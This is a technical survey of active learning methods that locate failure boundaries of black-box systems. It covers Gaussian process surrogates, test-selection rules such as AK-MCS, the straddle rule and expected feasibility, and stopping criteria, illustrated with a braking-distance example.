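# Active learning for finding failure boundaries in high-dimensional black-box systems

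## Failure boundaries, black-box tests and Gaussian processes

Active learning methods for failure boundaries use a limited number of tests to find the conditions under which a system fails. The system may be a computer model of a bridge, a flight simulator or a neural network. The methods treat it as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. They choose each new test based on earlier results, and they fit a fast statistical model, called a surrogate, to predict the system's output at untested inputs. In most of the literature, the surrogate is a Gaussian process (GP), a probability model over functions that gives both a prediction and an uncertainty at every input.

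Using few tests matters because a single test can be expensive. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives car body design as an example. Engineers want to find every design for which a head injury measure stays below a safe limit, and testing each design requires a run of a crash simulator and perhaps, later, a real crash. The paper's other example is a trained vision model whose owner wants to know at which image brightness or camera angle its accuracy drops below an acceptable level.

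### The score, the threshold and the boundary

For example, an automatic braking system might have to stop a car before it reaches an obstacle 50 metres ahead. The car's speed, the friction of the road and the delay of the sensor form the input vector $x$. A test runs the system once at a chosen $x$ and returns a numerical score $f(x)$, which here is the stopping distance in metres. The system fails when $f(x) \geq h$, where the threshold $h$ is 50. The failure region is the set of all inputs at which the system fails, and the failure boundary is the surface that separates this region from the rest of the input space.

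Suppose, for illustration, that the true score follows the textbook formula

$$f(v, \mu, \tau) = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

the distance covered during the delay $\tau$ plus the braking distance at speed $v$ and friction $\mu$, with $g = 9.81$ m/s². The tester does not have this formula and sees only its outputs. With friction 0.7 and a delay of half a second, the car fails from 23.0 m/s upwards (83 km/h). On a slippery road with friction 0.2 it fails from 13.1 m/s (47 km/h). Both points lie on the boundary, which is a curved sheet in the three-dimensional space of inputs.

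A boundary generally has one dimension fewer than the space it divides, so it consists of isolated points when there is one input, curves when there are two and surfaces when there are three. *Active Learning for Excursion Set Estimation* (Cranmer, Heinrich and Louppe, 2019) describes this for particle physics, where researchers need such contours to mark the parameter values that their data exclude.

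*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) counts a system as a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A large neural network therefore qualifies even if the tester has all its weights. Passing a thousand black-box tests only raises the tester's confidence that a system won't fail, whereas formal verification can prove it for a small system.

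For a continuous score, the boundary is the set of inputs where $f(x) = h$. This is called a level set, hence the name level set estimation. The equation can miss the boundary when the score jumps. Suppose the anti-lock controller drops out at a certain speed and the stopping distance jumps from 45 metres to 60. No input then gives exactly the threshold of 50 metres, so the level set is empty, even though the car passes on one side of that speed and fails on the other. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) make this point in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, and for such systems they prefer to learn the division into pass and fail without modelling the score.

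Some systems have no score to model. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that detects runways in images, and each test showed only whether the network had detected the runway. Such a result gives less information than a score. If a car must stop within 50 metres, it passes whether it stops after 20 metres or 49, but the 49-metre measurement also shows that the failure boundary is close.

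### Three goals and how to measure them

People who test for failures may want quite different things, and a method that serves one purpose can be a poor choice for another.

The least demanding goal is to find some failures. Corso and colleagues call this falsification, and a single counterexample is enough to achieve it. A more demanding version looks for the failure most likely to occur in operation. The natural measures are how many failures a method finds within a given test budget and how varied they are. Variety needs its own measure because an engineer learns little more from many similar failures than from one, and *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure.

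Mapping the whole boundary means classifying every input as safe or failing, including the ones nobody tests. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos, Casati and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this with searches that try to collect as many examples as possible from one class. *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast with optimisation, which can concentrate on a few promising areas, while a map has to be right across the entire input space.

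Gotovos and colleagues score their maps with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision $P$ (the share of predicted failures that are real) and recall $R$ (the share of real failures that the map predicts):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Theorists more often use the misclassified volume, the fraction of the input space that the map labels wrongly. The choice of measure matters when failures are rare. If the failure region fills 1% of the space, a map that labels everything safe has a misclassified volume of only 1% but an F1 score of zero. Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues instead allow errors near the threshold, calling a classification $\epsilon$-accurate if every misclassified input has a score within $\epsilon$ of it. With $\epsilon$ at half a metre, the braking map may mislabel a car that stops after 50.3 metres but not one that stops after 52.

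The remaining goal is to estimate how often failures will occur. For this one needs a probability density $p(x)$ for the conditions the system will meet, and the failure probability is then

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int \mathbb{1}\{f(x) \geq h\}\, p(x)\, dx,$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at failing inputs and 0 elsewhere. Relative error is the sensible measure. If the true probability is one in ten thousand, an estimate of zero is off by just 0.0001 in absolute terms and is useless. Drawing inputs at random and counting failures takes about a million tests to bring the typical relative error down to 10% at that probability.

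Moss and colleagues argue that estimating the failure probability also reveals failures, including the most likely one. That seems right, but it doesn't necessarily give a complete map of the boundary. Conditions that almost never occur add almost nothing to the probability, so the boundary can remain uncertain there. Mapping the whole boundary is also not the most efficient way to estimate the probability. Booth and Renganathan (2025), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, found that using every test to locate the boundary gave worse estimates than stopping once the surrogate no longer improved and using the remaining tests to check doubtful cases.

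### How a Gaussian process predicts untested inputs

A few tests cannot determine a function by themselves, because the stopping distance at an untested speed could in principle be anything. Gotovos and colleagues consider the problem hopeless without some assumption about $f$. A Gaussian process expresses such an assumption as probabilities. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook, define it by the single property that the scores at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve.

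Two functions specify a GP completely. The mean function $m(x)$ is the score one expects at $x$ before any test. The kernel $k(x, x')$ is the covariance between the scores at two inputs, and it governs how far a surprising result at one of them should shift the prediction at the other. A standard choice is the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

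Here $s$ is the typical size of the score's departures from the mean. The length-scale $\ell$ is roughly how far one has to move before the function can change much. Function values at inputs one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at two length-scales and 0.01 at three. Each input variable usually gets its own length-scale, since a metre per second of speed is not comparable to a second of delay. A variable with a very long length-scale barely affects the score.

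The mean and the kernel together form the prior, the state of knowledge before testing. Now suppose $n$ tests have returned scores $\mathbf{y}$, each with measurement noise of variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ (zero for a deterministic simulator). Conditioning the joint Gaussian on these results gives the posterior, which at any input $x$ is again Gaussian, with mean and variance

$$\mu_n(x) = m(x) + \mathbf{k}_n(x)^\top (\mathbf{K}_n + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1} (\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{m}),$$

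$$\sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_n(x)^\top (\mathbf{K}_n + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{k}_n(x).$$

The matrix $\mathbf{K}_n$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of tested inputs, the vector $\mathbf{k}_n(x)$ holds those between $x$ and each tested input, and $\mathbf{m}$ lists the prior means at the tested inputs. The posterior mean is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the differences between the observed outputs and their prior means. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus the reduction due to the tests. The probability that the system fails at $x$ is $\Phi\big((\mu_n(x) - h)/\sigma_n(x)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

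The braking system shows the formulas at work. Hold friction at 0.7 and delay at half a second, so that only speed varies, and take a prior mean of 50 m, $s = 20$ m, $\ell = 10$ m/s and no noise. A first test at 20 m/s returns 39.1 m, which is 10.9 m less than expected. What does this imply for 25 m/s? The correlation between the two speeds is $\exp(-5^2/200) = 0.882$. With a single test the matrices shrink to ordinary numbers:

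$$\mu_1 = 50 + 0.882 \times (-10.9) = 40.4 \text{ m}, \qquad \sigma_1 = 20\sqrt{1 - 0.882^2} = 9.4 \text{ m}.$$

On this evidence, the car has an estimated 15% chance of failing at 25 m/s. It actually needs 58.0 m at that speed and fails, so the prediction is off by nearly two standard deviations. A second test at 30 m/s gives 80.5 m. This moves the prediction at 25 m/s to 60.8 m, reduces its standard deviation to 3.5 m, and raises the estimated chance of failure to about 99.9%. The posterior mean now crosses 50 m at 22.7 m/s, while the true threshold is 23.0 m/s.

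This makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the prior happens to suit the curve. A real user also has to estimate $s$ and $\ell$ from data. In one experiment, on the response times of 1,768 internet servers, Gotovos and colleagues set aside 200 measurements to estimate them, even though the problem had only two inputs.

The variance formula does not include the test results $\mathbf{y}$. As Gramacy (2020) points out in the textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression*, how much one learns depends on where one tests, not on the results. Had the first braking test returned 60 m, the standard deviation at 25 m/s would still have been 9.4 m. This makes it convenient to plan a batch of tests before any results arrive. The drawback is that even a very surprising result can widen the uncertainty only through a new estimate of the kernel settings. Error bands typically look like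 those in Gramacy's worked example, a sine wave measured at eight points. They narrow to zero at the tests, widen between them and return to the width of the prior beyond the data. Far from every test, a GP's prediction about safety therefore depends only on the prior.

The squared exponential kernel also assumes a very smooth function. Betti and colleagues warn that smooth kernels blur jumps and so misplace the boundary. Moss and colleagues chose a rougher kernel, $s^2\exp(-\|x-x'\|/\ell)$, which lets the function vary more between neighbouring inputs. Their runway detector returned only ones and zeros, so they fitted the GP to transformed labels and passed its output through a logistic function. Every prediction lies between 0 and 1, and the boundary is at 0.5.

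A GP becomes slow as the number of tests grows because both formulas contain an inverse matrix. With $n$ tests, the matrix has $n$ rows and $n$ columns. The usual method clears the columns one at a time, updating up to $n^2$ entries for each, so the work grows as $n^3$. Going from 100 tests to 10,000 multiplies the work by a million. The added time is negligible when each test is an overnight crash simulation and only hundreds are run. Problems with many inputs tend to need far more tests, and the surrogate itself can then become a bottleneck.

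### What adaptive testing gains, and where the gain shrinks

The case for choosing tests one at a time is strongest with a single input. Suppose the speed is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the system passes below some unknown threshold and fails above it, with no noise in the results. A grid of about 1,000 evenly spaced tests locates the threshold to within an interval 0.001 wide. Bisection tests the midpoint, keeps the half that must contain the threshold and repeats, so ten tests narrow the interval to a width of 1/1,024.

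Castro and Nowak state in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* that the error of bisection after $n$ tests is at most $2^{-(n+1)}$, while tests fixed in advance achieve an error of order $1/n$. Ten more bisection tests therefore reduce the error bound by a factor of about a thousand, whereas a fixed grid would need about a thousand times as many tests for the same improvement.

Noise reduces this advantage by an amount that depends on the type of noise. If every answer is correct with a probability above one half by a fixed margin, a probabilistic version of bisection still converges exponentially. Convergence is slower if the probability of a correct answer falls to one half near the threshold, as it tends to when the inputs are measured with error. In the typical case, the excess error rate then falls as $n^{-1}$ with adaptive tests and as $n^{-2/3}$ with fixed ones, so cutting it tenfold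 takes 10 times as many adaptive tests or about 32 times as many fixed ones.

If road friction also varies, the boundary is a curve in a square. Castro and Nowak analyse a simple strategy that lays parallel lines across the square, finds the crossing on each line by one-dimensional search, and interpolates between the crossings. With lines 0.001 apart, this takes 1,000 lines at 10 tests each, or 10,000 tests, while a grid of the same fineness needs a million. If sensor delay varies as well, the boundary is a surface in a cube, and the strategy takes a million lines and 10 million tests, compared with a billion for the grid. Bisection reduces the tests along one dimension from 1,000 to 10, but the lines still have to cover the other dimensions.

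In theory, too, the advantage of adaptive tests shrinks as the number of inputs grows. If the tests are noise-free and the boundary has bounded slope but need not be any smoother, the misclassified volume with $d$ inputs and $n$ tests falls at best as $n^{-1/(d-1)}$ for adaptive tests and $n^{-1/d}$ for fixed ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million tests give errors of 0.000001 (adaptive) and 0.001 (fixed) with two inputs, 0.001 and 0.01 with three, and 0.22 and 0.25 with ten.

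Smoothness improves these rates. For a boundary with smoothness $\alpha$ (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), $(d-1)/\alpha$ replaces $d-1$, because a smooth boundary can be interpolated accurately between widely spaced lines. A Gaussian process uses smoothness without any lines, since each test affects the prediction at every input within about one length-scale.

All of this assumes that each line crosses the boundary exactly once. That holds for the braking system, because driving faster never shortens the stopping distance, but it doesn't hold for some other systems. Booth and Renganathan use a test function with four separate failure regions in only two inputs. After 20 evenly spread tests and 30 aimed at the boundary, their GP still misclassified some inputs near it. Bisection can't detect a separate failure region that no test has hit, so practical methods use some of their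 tests for exploration. Castro and Nowak also caution that many practical active learners start well and then fall behind random sampling, apparently because the first few results mislead them.

### One problem under several names

Structural engineers, who call the failure boundary the limit state, were the first to study it. *Active learning for structural reliability* (Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret, 2021) traces the engineers' methods to the 1970s, when the first-order reliability method replaced the boundary with a flat approximation around the most probable failure point. This works poorly if the boundary bends sharply or the structure can fail in several ways. Polynomial surrogates followed in the late 1980s, and then two GP methods that still dominate the field: efficient global reliability analysis in 2008 and active Kriging Monte Carlo simulation in 2011. Kriging is the older name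 for GP prediction and comes from geostatistics.

Statisticians who study computer simulations call the same problem contour location or set inversion. *Bayesian Active Learning of (small) Quantile Sets through Expected Estimator Modification* (2025) uses the second term. In machine learning, Bryan and colleagues proposed a rule in 2005 for choosing tests near a threshold, and Gotovos and colleagues published a related algorithm with a convergence guarantee in 2013.

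| Idea | Structural reliability | Computer experiments | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | reliability analysis | contour location, set inversion | level set estimation |
| Failure boundary | limit-state surface | contour, edge of the excursion set | level set, threshold boundary |
| Surrogate | Kriging model | GP surrogate, emulator | GP regression |
| Rule for choosing tests | learning function | acquisition criterion | acquisition function |

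Even the sign convention for failure differs. Moustapha and colleagues follow the engineering convention that a structure fails when its score is zero or below, whereas Booth and Renganathan count scores above a threshold as failures. Ideas have still passed between the three communities. The engineers took active learning from machine learning, and the 2008 method chooses its tests with a rule adapted from Bayesian optimisation, which uses GPs to find a function's maximum. Most of the reliability methods that Moustapha and colleagues survey change some part of the 2008 and 2011 designs.

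## How the next test is chosen

To search for a failure boundary, the tester first runs the system at a small set of inputs spread over the whole space. In structural reliability, this set usually contains a few tens of inputs, according to Moustapha and colleagues. A popular way to spread them is Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each input variable into as many slices as there are tests and puts exactly one test in each slice. The tester then fits a GP to the results and uses an acquisition function to rate many candidate inputs by how useful it would be to test them. The tester runs the best candidate, adds the result to the data, and refits the GP. This process repeats until a stopping rule applies or the budget runs out.

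Rating a candidate requires only the GP, so it usually takes much less time than running a test. In *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries* (2005), Bryan, Schneider and colleagues searched a space of seven cosmological parameters for the values that fit measurements of the cosmic microwave background. Choosing a test from 2,000 candidates took 20 seconds, and the simulation that followed took about three minutes.

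Bryan and colleagues drew new random candidates for every test, because a small region can lie between the points of a fixed grid and never be tested. Random candidates become sparse quickly as inputs are added. A thousand of them in four dimensions are spaced about as widely as 31 in two. When the team tried 31 candidates on a problem with two inputs, the number of tests needed rose only from 106 to 123. This suggests that a thousand candidates may be enough for four inputs, but with ten inputs they are only about as dense as a grid with two points per input.

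Reliability engineers usually draw their candidates from the operating conditions instead, but such a pool can miss rare failures entirely. If one input in a million fails, a pool of 100,000 candidates has a 90% chance of containing no failing input.

### Close to the threshold or far from earlier tests

Suppose the threshold is $h = 0$ and the GP's predicted means at three candidates are all above zero. The GP then predicts a failure at each.

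| Candidate | Mean $\mu$ | Standard deviation $\sigma$ | Chance that the prediction is wrong | $U$ | Straddle value, $\beta = 1.96$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.1 | 42% | 0.2 | 0.176 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 11% | 1.25 | 0.568 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00003% | 5 | −0.030 |

The column headed $U$ holds the deviation number,

$$U(x) = \frac{|\mu(x) - h|}{\sigma(x)},$$

which measures the distance between the prediction and the threshold in standard deviations. The chance that the GP has put $x$ on the wrong side is $\Phi(-U)$, so $U = 2$ means a 2.28% chance of misclassification. Echard, Gayton and Lemaire built this number into AK-MCS, the 2011 active Kriging method. AK-MCS draws a large random population of inputs, lets the GP classify nearly all of them, and runs the real system only where $U$ is smallest. Here that is A.

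Bryan and colleagues proposed the straddle rule, which tests the candidate with the largest value of

$$\beta\,\sigma(x) - |\mu(x) - h|.$$

The value is positive exactly when the interval $\mu \pm \beta\sigma$ contains the threshold, and a multiplier of 1.96 gives an ordinary 95% interval. This rule picks B.

The system has nearly equal chances of being safe or failing at A, and a test would settle which. But A's true score is very probably within about 0.2 of the threshold, and the small standard deviation means that the GP already predicts nearby scores fairly well, so the test will move the boundary only a little. A test at B will most likely confirm that the system fails there. But no earlier test can be close to B, so the result will reduce uncertainty across the whole neighbourhood, with about a one in ten chance of showing that an area marked as failing is actually safe. C isn't worth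 testing under either rule, although its predicted score is much closer to the threshold than B's.

A is better for counting failures, because a wrong label adds the same error to the count however close the score is to the threshold. B is better for someone who wants to map the whole boundary and can accept small errors in the score.

A serious flaw of using $U$ alone is that it equals zero everywhere on the predicted boundary, whether there are many tests nearby or none. Bryan and colleagues found that rules of this kind reach one point near the boundary and then keep choosing tests around it. They compared several rules by the number of tests needed to classify 99% of inputs correctly (95% for the function with four inputs). Their entropy rule measures how uncertain the classification is and always chooses the same test as $U$.

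| Rule | Two inputs, smooth function | Two inputs, function with jumps | Four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Entropy | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 6,121 |
| Largest variance | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
| Entropy × variance | 117 | 1,621 | 1,210 |
| Chance of error × $\sigma$ | 113 | 740 | 1,362 |
| Straddle | 106 | 963 | 1,265 |

With two inputs, the entropy rule did much worse than choosing tests at random. Testing wherever the variance is largest avoids getting stuck but puts most of the tests far from the boundary. The rules that combine the two considerations needed roughly half as many tests as the variance rule on the smooth functions, and an even smaller fraction on the function with jumps. Bryan and colleagues conclude that the best rule doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but going from two inputs to four is weak evidence for that. The straddle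 rule also needed about 12 times as many tests on the four-input function, even though the required accuracy was lower.

AK-MCS has probably lasted because it chooses each test from a fixed population of sampled inputs. According to the documentation page *Principle of AK methods*, the software picks the sampled input with the smallest $U$ instead of solving the full optimisation problem. Few sampled inputs lie exactly on the predicted boundary, and with a deterministic simulator a tested input has no uncertainty left, so the next test has to use a different input.

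Ngo and colleagues dealt with the flaw directly in 2024. Their rule tests where

$$\frac{\sigma(x)}{\max(\epsilon,\ |\mu(x) - h|)}$$

is largest. Without the small constant $\epsilon$, this would be $1/U$. With it, all candidates within $\epsilon$ of the threshold count as equally close, and among them the most uncertain wins. In the example, raising $\epsilon$ above 0.125 changes the choice from A to B.

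### Expected feasibility

The efficient global reliability analysis that engineers introduced before AK-MCS uses another compromise. Bichon, Eldred and colleagues (2007), in *Multimodal Reliability Assessment for Complex Engineering Applications using Efficient Global Optimization*, started from expected improvement, a rule for finding a function's minimum. That rule asks by how much a test can be expected to beat the best result so far. When the target is a boundary, there is no best result to beat. The expected feasibility function instead asks how close to the threshold the new result is likely to land:

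$$\mathrm{EFF}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(2\sigma(x) - |f(x) - h|,\ 0\big)\big].$$

The expectation is over the GP's prediction for $f(x)$. A possible result adds to the score only if it lies within two standard deviations of the threshold, and it adds more the closer it lies. The integral has a closed form in $\Phi$ and the normal density, so the rule takes only slightly more computation than the others. The score is 0.121 for A, 0.624 for B and almost zero for C, so this rule chooses B, as the straddle rule does.

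The rules agree because each multiplies $\sigma$ by a decreasing function of $U$. The straddle value is $\sigma(1.96 - U)$, Bryan and colleagues' product of error chance and standard deviation is $\sigma\,\Phi(-U)$, and expected feasibility has the same form. They differ only in how fast the second factor falls as $U$ grows. For a candidate that, like B, lies 1.25 standard deviations from the threshold to tie with one on the predicted boundary, its standard deviation must be 1.6 times as large under expected feasibility, 2.8 times under the straddle rule and 4.7 times under the product rule. Expected feasibility therefore explores the most. It isn't surprising that rules with such similar structures performed similarly in the 2005 experiments.

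All of these rules also favour points near the edges of the input space, where $\sigma$ is large because the GP has data on one side only. Bryan and colleagues warn that the straddle rule can test the edges too often. This problem gets worse with many inputs and is partly why Ngo and colleagues, in their 2026 work on trust regions, pair a global rule with a local one that works near the boundary.

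### Classifying inputs along the way

The straddle rule proposes tests but does not say when an input is settled. In *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, Gotovos and colleagues use the same intervals for both purposes. For every input in a finite set, their algorithm keeps an interval $C_t(x)$, the overlap of all the intervals $\mu \pm \beta\sigma$ computed so far, which can therefore only shrink. If the whole interval lies above the threshold, the input joins the failing set, and if it all lies below, the safe set. A tolerance $\epsilon$ relaxes both conditions, so that an interval may extend past the threshold by up to that amount. The next test goes to the unclassified input with the greatest ambiguity,

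$$a_t(x) = \min\{\max C_t(x) - h,\ h - \min C_t(x)\},$$

which is how far the interval extends past the threshold on its shorter side. If one uses only the latest interval, the ambiguity equals the straddle value.

In the example, the interval for C runs from 0.030 to 0.070, so the algorithm immediately classifies C as failing. The intervals for A (−0.176 to 0.216) and B (−0.568 to 2.568) both contain zero. With a tolerance of 0.2, the algorithm also classifies A as failing, and only B still needs a test. The tolerance avoids tests on inputs where a mistake would be small.

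This algorithm never revises a label. This makes it easier to prove that the algorithm finishes, but an early mistake stays in the map. Ishibashi and colleagues saw this effect in MELK, a more recent method that also never revises labels. On data from silicon ingots, MELK's F1 score levelled off below those of the methods that do revise them.

Confidence intervals also help when several tests must run at the same time. The candidates with the highest values tend to sit close together and give much the same information. A GP's variance does not depend on the results, so after each choice in the batch Gotovos and colleagues updated the variances as if the test had been done, left the means alone, and chose again. Dakota's *Efficient Global Optimization*, a manual page for engineering software from Sandia National Laboratories, describes an equivalent method, which treats the pending test as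 if it had returned exactly its predicted value. On measurements of algae in Lake Zurich, batches of 30 chosen in this way did almost as well as single tests. With single tests, the measuring boat had to travel over six times as far to reach an F1 score of 0.95.

### Setting the multiplier

In the three-candidate example, the straddle rule picks B if $\beta$ is above 1.4 and A if it is below. There is no way to tell from a particular system's properties whether $\beta = 1.96$ is right for it.

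Theory does supply a value, but not one that people like to use. The convergence proof of Gotovos and colleagues needs a multiplier of

$$\sqrt{2\log\left(\frac{|D|\,\pi^2 t^2}{6\delta}\right)}$$

at test number $t$, where $|D|$ is the number of inputs to classify and $\delta$ the accepted chance of error. With 10,000 inputs, 100 tests and a 5% chance of error, this comes to 6.6. Intervals that wide leave almost everything unclassified for a long time. In their own experiments the team set the multiplier to 3.

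The randomised straddle rule of 2024 removes the setting. Before each test, it draws a random number from the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and uses the square root as $\beta$. Half of the resulting values are below 1.18, and about 15% exceed 1.96. The rule would choose B in about 38% of cases and A in nearly all the others, so it alternates between refining the boundary and exploring. The distribution does not depend on the number of candidates or the length of the search, and the rule still has a convergence guarantee.

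### Looking one test ahead

All the rules so far score a candidate using only the GP's prediction at that input, so they account for a test's effect on predictions at other inputs only indirectly, through $\sigma$. Look-ahead rules compute that effect explicitly.

Stepwise uncertainty reduction, the most direct version, chooses the test expected to leave the lowest total chance of misclassification, summed over all inputs. For each candidate, it averages this total over the results that are possible under the GP. Suppose that a noise-free test at A would settle only A, removing 0.4207 expected errors, while a test at B would remove 0.11 at B itself. If the test at B also settled three equally doubtful neighbours, it would remove 0.4226 in total, and B would narrowly be chosen. Neither $U$ nor the straddle rule accounts for a test's effect on neighbouring inputs.

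Averaging over imagined results sounds laborious, but for a GP much of it has a formula. Inatsu, Karasuyama and colleagues (2019), in *Active learning for level set estimation under cost-dependent input uncertainty*, derived one for the expected number of inputs that will be classified after one more test. Consider a test at $x$ and its effect on another input $a$. The new standard deviation at $a$ is known in advance. The new mean is unknown, but from today's viewpoint it follows a normal distribution around the current mean, with standard deviation

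$$\tau = \frac{|k_n(a, x)|}{\sqrt{\sigma_n^2(x) + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}},$$

where $k_n$ is the covariance after $n$ tests. The chance that the test will put $a$ in the failing set is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_n(a) - \beta\,\sigma_{\text{new}}(a) - h + \epsilon}{\tau}\right),$$

a similar term gives the chance for the safe set, and summing over all $a$ gives the expected count. Inatsu and colleagues needed this for quality control in manufacturing, where a cheap X-ray device may hit a different spot from the one intended. They average the gain over the spots that the device might hit and divide by the cost of using it.

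Early in a search, there may be no single test that is likely to classify any inputs, so a rule that counts newly classified inputs can't distinguish between candidates. *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation Using Gaussian Processes* (Zanette, 2018) adds a variance term to such a rule, which keeps the search exploring even if the GP's prior assumptions are wrong. Inatsu and colleagues instead choose some tests at random.

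*Truncated Variance Reduction*, by Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, chooses the test that most reduces the sum of the variances over all unclassified inputs. Reductions in a variance below the current target are not counted, and once the variances reach the target, the algorithm lowers it. The algorithm can calculate exactly how each candidate test would change the variances before running it, so it does not need hypothetical results. It uses the actual results only to decide which inputs remain unclassified.

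Look-ahead rules need more computing time. With 2,000 candidates and 10,000 inputs to classify, a look-ahead rule evaluates 20 million terms to choose each test, compared with 2,000 for the straddle rule. Ngo and colleagues describe Zanette's rule as very computationally intensive for this reason. The extra time hardly matters when a test takes all night, but if a simulator runs in a second, choosing tests could use up most of the available time.

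It's less clear how much the choice of rule matters in practice. On the Lake Zurich data and on internet response times, Gotovos and colleagues found that their algorithm and the straddle rule performed about equally, and that both clearly beat testing where the variance is largest. But in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025) compared five published or new rules with the largest-variance rule on three noisy test functions and two silicon ingots, and found none significantly better. Their test functions had only two inputs and 400 candidates, and the noise was strong. Under those conditions, a search covers the space quickly and uses its remaining tests to average out noise, which any reasonable rule can do. I expect a good rule to matter more in problems like those behind the 2005 results, where the boundary is a small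 part of a larger space.

### When to stop

Many searches stop only when the test budget runs out. This wastes tests if the map of the failure boundary was finished long before, and it doesn't show whether the map is accurate.

AK-MCS stops when every candidate has $U > 2$. Moustapha and colleagues describe this as extremely conservative, because in a pool of 100,000 candidates, a few will lie almost exactly on the boundary, and the search must continue until $U$ exceeds 2 at each of them. Measurement noise makes this even harder. If a candidate's true score is 0.001 from the threshold, the GP's standard deviation there must fall to 0.0005 to reach $U = 2$. When each test has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, that takes about 40,000 repeated tests of a single input. Some engineers therefore use an average over the pool, or accept a small share of candidates with $U$ below 2.

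Bichon and colleagues' method stops when the largest expected feasibility falls below 0.001. How strict this threshold is depends on the units of the score. On the predicted boundary, expected feasibility is 1.22 times the GP's standard deviation, so if the score is a stopping distance in metres, the standard deviation there has to fall below 0.8 millimetres. If the same distance is in kilometres, the standard deviation only has to fall below 0.8 metres.

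Stopping rules based on stability, by contrast, tend to stop too early. They end testing when the estimated boundary or failure probability no longer changes from one test to the next. But a poor GP can also be stable, for instance if the last few tests all fell in an area it already predicted well while a failure region remains undiscovered. Engineers usually require stability over two or three rounds in a row, and sometimes up to ten. Another approach computes the failure probability from $\mu - 2\sigma$ and again from $\mu + 2\sigma$, and stops when the two results are close. In their benchmark, Moustapha and colleagues compared the two results on the reliability index, a rescaled version of the failure probability, and required a gap of at most 1% for three consecutive rounds.

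Ishibashi and colleagues offer a rule with a stated guarantee. They allow three labels for each input: failing, safe, and too close to call, which means that the true score lies within $\epsilon/2$ of the threshold. The GP gives a probability for each label. Let $r(x)$ be the chance that the most probable label is wrong,

$$r(x) = \min\{\Pr(\text{failing}),\ \Pr(\text{safe}),\ \Pr(\text{not too close to call})\}.$$

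The next test goes where $r(x)$ is largest, and the search stops when

$$\sum_x r(x) \leq 1 - \delta.$$

The chance that at least one label is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, so at that point the whole map is correct with probability at least $\delta$, which the team sets to 0.99. The third label lets the search end because, at an input exactly on the threshold, the chances of failing and of being safe stay near one half however many tests are run, but the chance that the score lies outside the margin falls to zero.

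The margin also determines which test comes next. If the label "too close to call" covers scores within 0.1 of the threshold, A has a 33% chance of error and B has 11%, so the rule selects A. With a margin of 0.25, A's chance of error drops to 1.4%, so the rule selects B.

In the team's experiments, waiting until every input had been classified usually used up the budget. A competing rule draws many possible functions from the GP, computes an F1 score for each, and stops when 95% of the scores exceed a target, here 0.95. This rule often stopped too early, and on two of the three test functions the true F1 score tended to be below the target. The new rule stopped after the scores had levelled off. If anything, it stops late, because adding up the error probabilities overestimates the total when errors at neighbouring inputs are correlated.

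Its guarantee can be looser than it sounds, though. The team derives $\epsilon$ from the noise and a minimum number of observations per input, which they set to five. For the Branin function, one of their three test functions, with a threshold of 100 and a noise standard deviation of 20, the formula allows a margin of up to about 38 on either side of the threshold. A map with many inputs in that band can satisfy the guarantee and still be of little use to an engineer.

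### Failure regions that the model rules out

All the rules in this section for choosing tests and for stopping rely on the GP's standard deviation. Bichon and colleagues point out that the usual variance formula treats the estimated kernel settings as known.

A length-scale that is too long can make the GP underestimate the chance of failure between tests. Suppose failure means a score of zero or more, and the kernel is squared exponential with $s = 1$. Tests at $x = 4$ and $x = 6$ have both returned −1, which is also the prior mean. With a length-scale of 3, the standard deviation at $x = 5$ is 0.078 and $U$ is 12.8, so the predicted chance of failure there is practically zero. With a length-scale of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.98, $U$ is 1.02, and the chance of failure is 15%.

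The two tests cannot rule out the shorter length-scale. Their equal results are what a slowly varying function would produce, so maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, favours the longer one. If the system has a narrow failure region around $x = 5$, then $U$, the straddle rule and expected feasibility will not select a test there, a look-ahead rule will predict no information gain from one, and the 99% guarantee will treat the input as already classified. More tests elsewhere may not help, because if their results look equally smooth, the GP fit will favour the wrong length-scale even more strongly.

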